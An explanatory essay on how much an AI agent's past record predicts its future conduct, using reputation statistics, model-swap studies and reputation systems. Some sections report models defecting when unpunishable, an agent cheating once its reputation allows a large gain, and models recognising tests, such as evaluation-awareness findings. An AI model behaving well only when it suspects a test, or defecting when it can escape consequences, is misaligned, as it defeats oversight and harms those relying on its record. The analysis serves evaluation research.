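The estimated probability that the next act will be good is 0.5 with no record, 8/10 (0.8) after seven good acts and one bad one, and 51/52 (0.98) after fifty good acts and no bad ones. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) adapts this system to language models that negotiate with one another. A model reads the public transcript and counts events such as broken commitments. Ordinary code, not the model, then turns the counts into a trust score.

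The estimate depends only on the number of acts of each kind. This is justified if the acts are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would lose no information. Suppose an agent cooperated 25 times with regular partners and then defected 25 times against strangers. The formula gives a 0.5 probability of cooperation on the next act, even though the type of partner predicts every act in the record.

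*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes a similar assumption when it pools answers to different prompts, but only for prompts that measure the same thing with the same task, answer format and scoring. Fifty rounds of one game may well be exchangeable with each other, but none of them is exchangeable with the business deal.

A simple correction is to count similar acts for less. If any two acts in the same situation have a correlation of r, beyond what the agent's overall cooperation rate explains, the average of n acts is only as precise as the average of

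n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. This number is the effective sample size. It follows from the same arithmetic as the Spearman-Brown formula, and however large n becomes, it never exceeds 1/r.

With r = 0.9, fifty cooperative acts in one situation count as 50/45.1, or about 1.1, independent acts, which lowers the estimate from 0.98 to 2.1/3.1, or 0.68. If the fifty acts are spread evenly over ten situations, each group of five counts as about 1.09 independent acts and the whole record as about 10.9, so the estimate is 0.92.

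This is an approximation, because the beta formula was made for whole acts, not 1.1 acts, and the correction treats every pair of situations as equally different. It is close here, since a fuller calculation, in which the agent has a separate cooperation rate in each situation, gives 0.69 and 0.93. The choice of r matters far more. For fifty acts in one situation, the estimate is 0.75 if r is 0.5 and 0.90 if r is 0.1. An r of 0.9 would not be extreme for a model like GPT-4, which cooperated almost always in one story about the prisoner's dilemma and never in another.

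The low estimate applies only to a new situation. For round fifty-one of the same game, the fuller calculation gives more than 99%.

Like Kelley's formula, the beta estimate moves the observed rate towards an average, but it uses 0.5 as that average. If similar agents cooperate in 30% of cases, the 1 in the numerator should be 0.6, which lowers the estimate for fifty acts in one situation from 0.68 to 0.55.

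Several agents can also count as one if they run on the same model. If fifty such agents all cooperate, their acts are correlated in much the same way as fifty runs of one agent. *MiniRep* (2026), a reputation system for groups of models that debate a question, limits the combined influence of agents that share a model.

### Rare, costly and final acts

Some acts matter even if they almost never happen, such as an agent emptying a client's account. If each of n independent trials has probability p of failure, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a p of roughly 3/n, the highest failure rate still plausible after n clean trials. Fifty clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%, and three hundred with up to about 1%. Showing that failures happen less than once in ten thousand trials takes about thirty thousand clean trials.

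The upper bound on the failure rate holds only for trials like those in the record. Three hundred correctly paid invoices of $100 support a limit of 1% on the chance of an error with the next small invoice, but they set no limit for a transfer of a million dollars. The trials must also be independent. If the fifty clean acts come from ten situations and are equivalent to only 10.9 independent trials, the bound rises from 6% to about 24%.

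A good record can even make a costly failure more likely. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had built up through honest sales and by praising each other. Gatta and colleagues model this temptation for agents whose reputation brings in business. Cheating pays if

gain from cheating + value of starting again > value of carrying on honestly.

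Suppose keeping its current identity is worth $100,000 to an agent, and switching to a new one is worth $65,000 after setup costs. Cheating is profitable once the agent can take more than $35,000. Clients entrust more money to an agent with a better record, so a long run of small, honest deals may lead to the first deal large enough to make cheating profitable. If the agent must also leave a $20,000 deposit, which it loses if it cheats, the threshold rises to $55,000, though Gatta and colleagues point out that deposits also make honest work more expensive.

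Many models defect in the last round of a game, when nobody can punish them. If an operator can discard an agent's name, any round can be the last one under that name, so the agent can defect without waiting for the game to end. The agent may never work this out itself, but its operator can, and can then change the agent's instructions.

The stranger can change the deal instead of improving the forecast. Paying in stages keeps the amount at risk in each stage close to the amounts in the record. Holding back part of the payment until the end gives the party being paid something to lose in the last stage.

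### After a new prompt or a new model

Even an accurate record describes the agent only as it was when the record was made. Operators often replace the model behind an agent but keep its written personality, rules and memories, expecting it to behave as before. Kang, Hsu and colleagues tested that expectation in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), using 96 workplace scenarios in which someone pressed the agent to break a rule. They gave three models the same description of a rule-abiding assistant and the same three memories of resisting pressure.

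| Model | Followed the rule under pressure | Change when repeated | Effect of the description and memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 93.8% | −0.5 points | −0.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94.5% | +0.2 points | +1.2 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.1% | −0.8 points | +5.8 points |

Gemma differed from the other two models by more than chance would explain, though only narrowly in DeepSeek's case. An operator who moved the agent from Gemma to GLM would see the violation rate more than double, from 2.9% to 6.2%. Asking the agent wouldn't have revealed this, because in every run, every model stated a strong commitment to the rules before the scenario began.

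Kang and colleagues detected no change in the agent's behaviour after a swap between GLM and DeepSeek, but their evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that the swap preserved it. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.8 to +3.5 points, which includes gaps as large as the one they found between Gemma and GLM.

In the last column of the table, which covers new prompts, the same text made Gemma clearly more compliant but had no detectable effect on the other two models. An operator therefore can't assume that a prompt that worked on the old model will work on its replacement, and an outsider can't tell what effect a prompt will have just by reading it.

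Changing the model can also improve an agent's behaviour. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol in higher-risk scenarios. If that also holds for the deals an agent handles, predictions based on its record with Sol would underestimate how safely it behaves after an upgrade to Astra.

To account for change, Jøsang and Ismail's system gradually forgets old behaviour. With each new act, it multiplies the weight of all earlier acts by a factor such as 0.9, at which even an endless record never counts as more than ten acts. This suits people, who mostly change gradually, better than software that can change overnight. If an agent cooperates fifty times and its operator then installs a new model that defects five times in a row, the estimated probability of cooperation is still 57% with a factor of 0.9, and 89% without forgetting.

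If the operator announces an update, someone relying on the record can predict better by discounting the old record once, at the update, and giving new acts full weight. If the update is unannounced, this works only if someone is monitoring the model. An operator who wants a record to be useful could publish the model version and a code identifying the system prompt with every act, so that others can see which acts came from the same agent.

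### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a business deal with a stranger, fifty rounds of the prisoner's dilemma look like a test. If a model can tell the difference, it may have a disposition to behave well that depends on noticing that it is being tested. Its behaviour in the game then might not predict its behaviour in the deal, because the whole record comes from situations that look like tests.

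Developers now look for signs that their own models suspect they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests, the model's internal activity showed signs that it was privately considering whether it was being tested. A model's written output may reveal less. According to the news site Forkast, the evaluation group Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned that the drop could mean either that the model suspects tests less often or that evaluators can see its suspicion less often.

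Suppose a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and it passes all 300 tests it is given. If it suspected 29% of them, only the other 213 are evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from roughly 1% to 1.4%. If it suspected 90%, only 30 provide that evidence, and the bound is roughly 10%.

The average share of tests that a model suspects can be misleading, because suspicion isn't spread evenly. In Mythos Preview, clear written signs of suspicion appeared mainly in the most extreme scenarios and in those designed to look like tests. Testers also rely on extreme scenarios to look for rare and disastrous acts, so the model may recognise nearly all the tests that matter most. Anthropic drew this conclusion about an earlier model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and declined to report full results from a set of extreme scenarios involving blackmail and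 attempted murder because it did not trust them to represent behaviour in real situations of that kind (quoted in Willison, 2025).

An honest model may recognise that a scenario is artificial and still act as it would have otherwise. Testers can check whether recognition changes a model's behaviour by comparing its responses to the same scenario with and without the features that suggest a test. Records from ordinary work avoid much of this problem, since there is usually no test to recognise, but they rarely include extreme cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and recommends considering that absence alongside the findings on test awareness and the limits of monitoring.

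### Whether the record is worth having

Two papers propose using reputation for agents even though they recognise that an agent's reliability depends heavily on context. Every deal has a new partner, prompt and task, so a record of earlier deals could be nearly worthless for a system whose behaviour is this sensitive to context. *MiniRep* asks whether past performance can guide decisions when reliability depends so heavily on the task and agents may adapt their behaviour, and it combines an agent's history with its behaviour on the current task. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) describes the reliability of such agents as "highly context-dependent" and proposes reputations that take context into account.

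The opposite view is that a record sorted by situation could be more informative for a model than for a person. *CADMAS-CTX* (Qiao, 2026) gives some evidence that sorting helps. Its system records each agent's successes separately for each kind of task, using beta distributions, and lowers an agent's score when there is little evidence. On GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI assistants, a team of GPT-4o agents that used these records to assign tasks solved 44.2% of them, compared with 38.1% for a team with one overall record per skill. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software repairs, the figures were 31.4% and 22.3%.

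Almost none of the improvement on GAIA came from the easiest tasks, where the two teams scored 48.5% and 48.2%. On the hardest tasks, the team with sorted records scored 18.0% and the other team scored 5.1%. An overall record is good enough when most agents can do the job, but it fails when an agent that is good at easy work gets a hard task. These results concern ability, not honesty or cooperation, and the models are old. The penalty for thin evidence may also account for some of the improvement.

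Sorting fifty acts into ten kinds of situation leaves only five acts for each kind. With people, it is often impossible to collect more. Nobody can put a business partner through the same crisis ten times, and a partner who has been through it once will remember it. With a model, a tester can collect more by running further trials in fresh sessions.

The earlier variances show how much a record of past behaviour helps with prediction. The table gives the stranger's remaining uncertainty about how an agent's typical behaviour in a new situation differs from that of other agents in the same situation. This uncertainty is a standard deviation, on a scale where single runs of different models in one situation have a standard deviation of 1.

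| Evidence | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| 50 runs in one other situation | 0.80 |
| 5 runs in each of 10 other situations | 0.74 |
| 1 run in the new situation | 0.46 |
| 10 runs in the new situation | 0.17 |

On these numbers, the stranger's fifty games reduce the uncertainty by only about 4%, so the sceptic is nearly right about them. Even the well-spread record, with its coefficient of 0.78, does little to improve a forecast about one particular situation, because it estimates the agent's average and not its departures from that average. A single trial of the deal itself improves the forecast more than either record, provided the trial is realistic enough to count as the same situation and the model does not treat it as a test.

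A record's value as evidence also depends on who runs the trials. An operator can retest an agent at will and publish only the favourable results. If an agent cooperates in ten situations out of twenty and the operator reports only those ten, the stranger will see a varied and spotless record. A sorted record is therefore much more convincing if the stranger, or someone independent of the operator, chose the situations before anyone saw the results.
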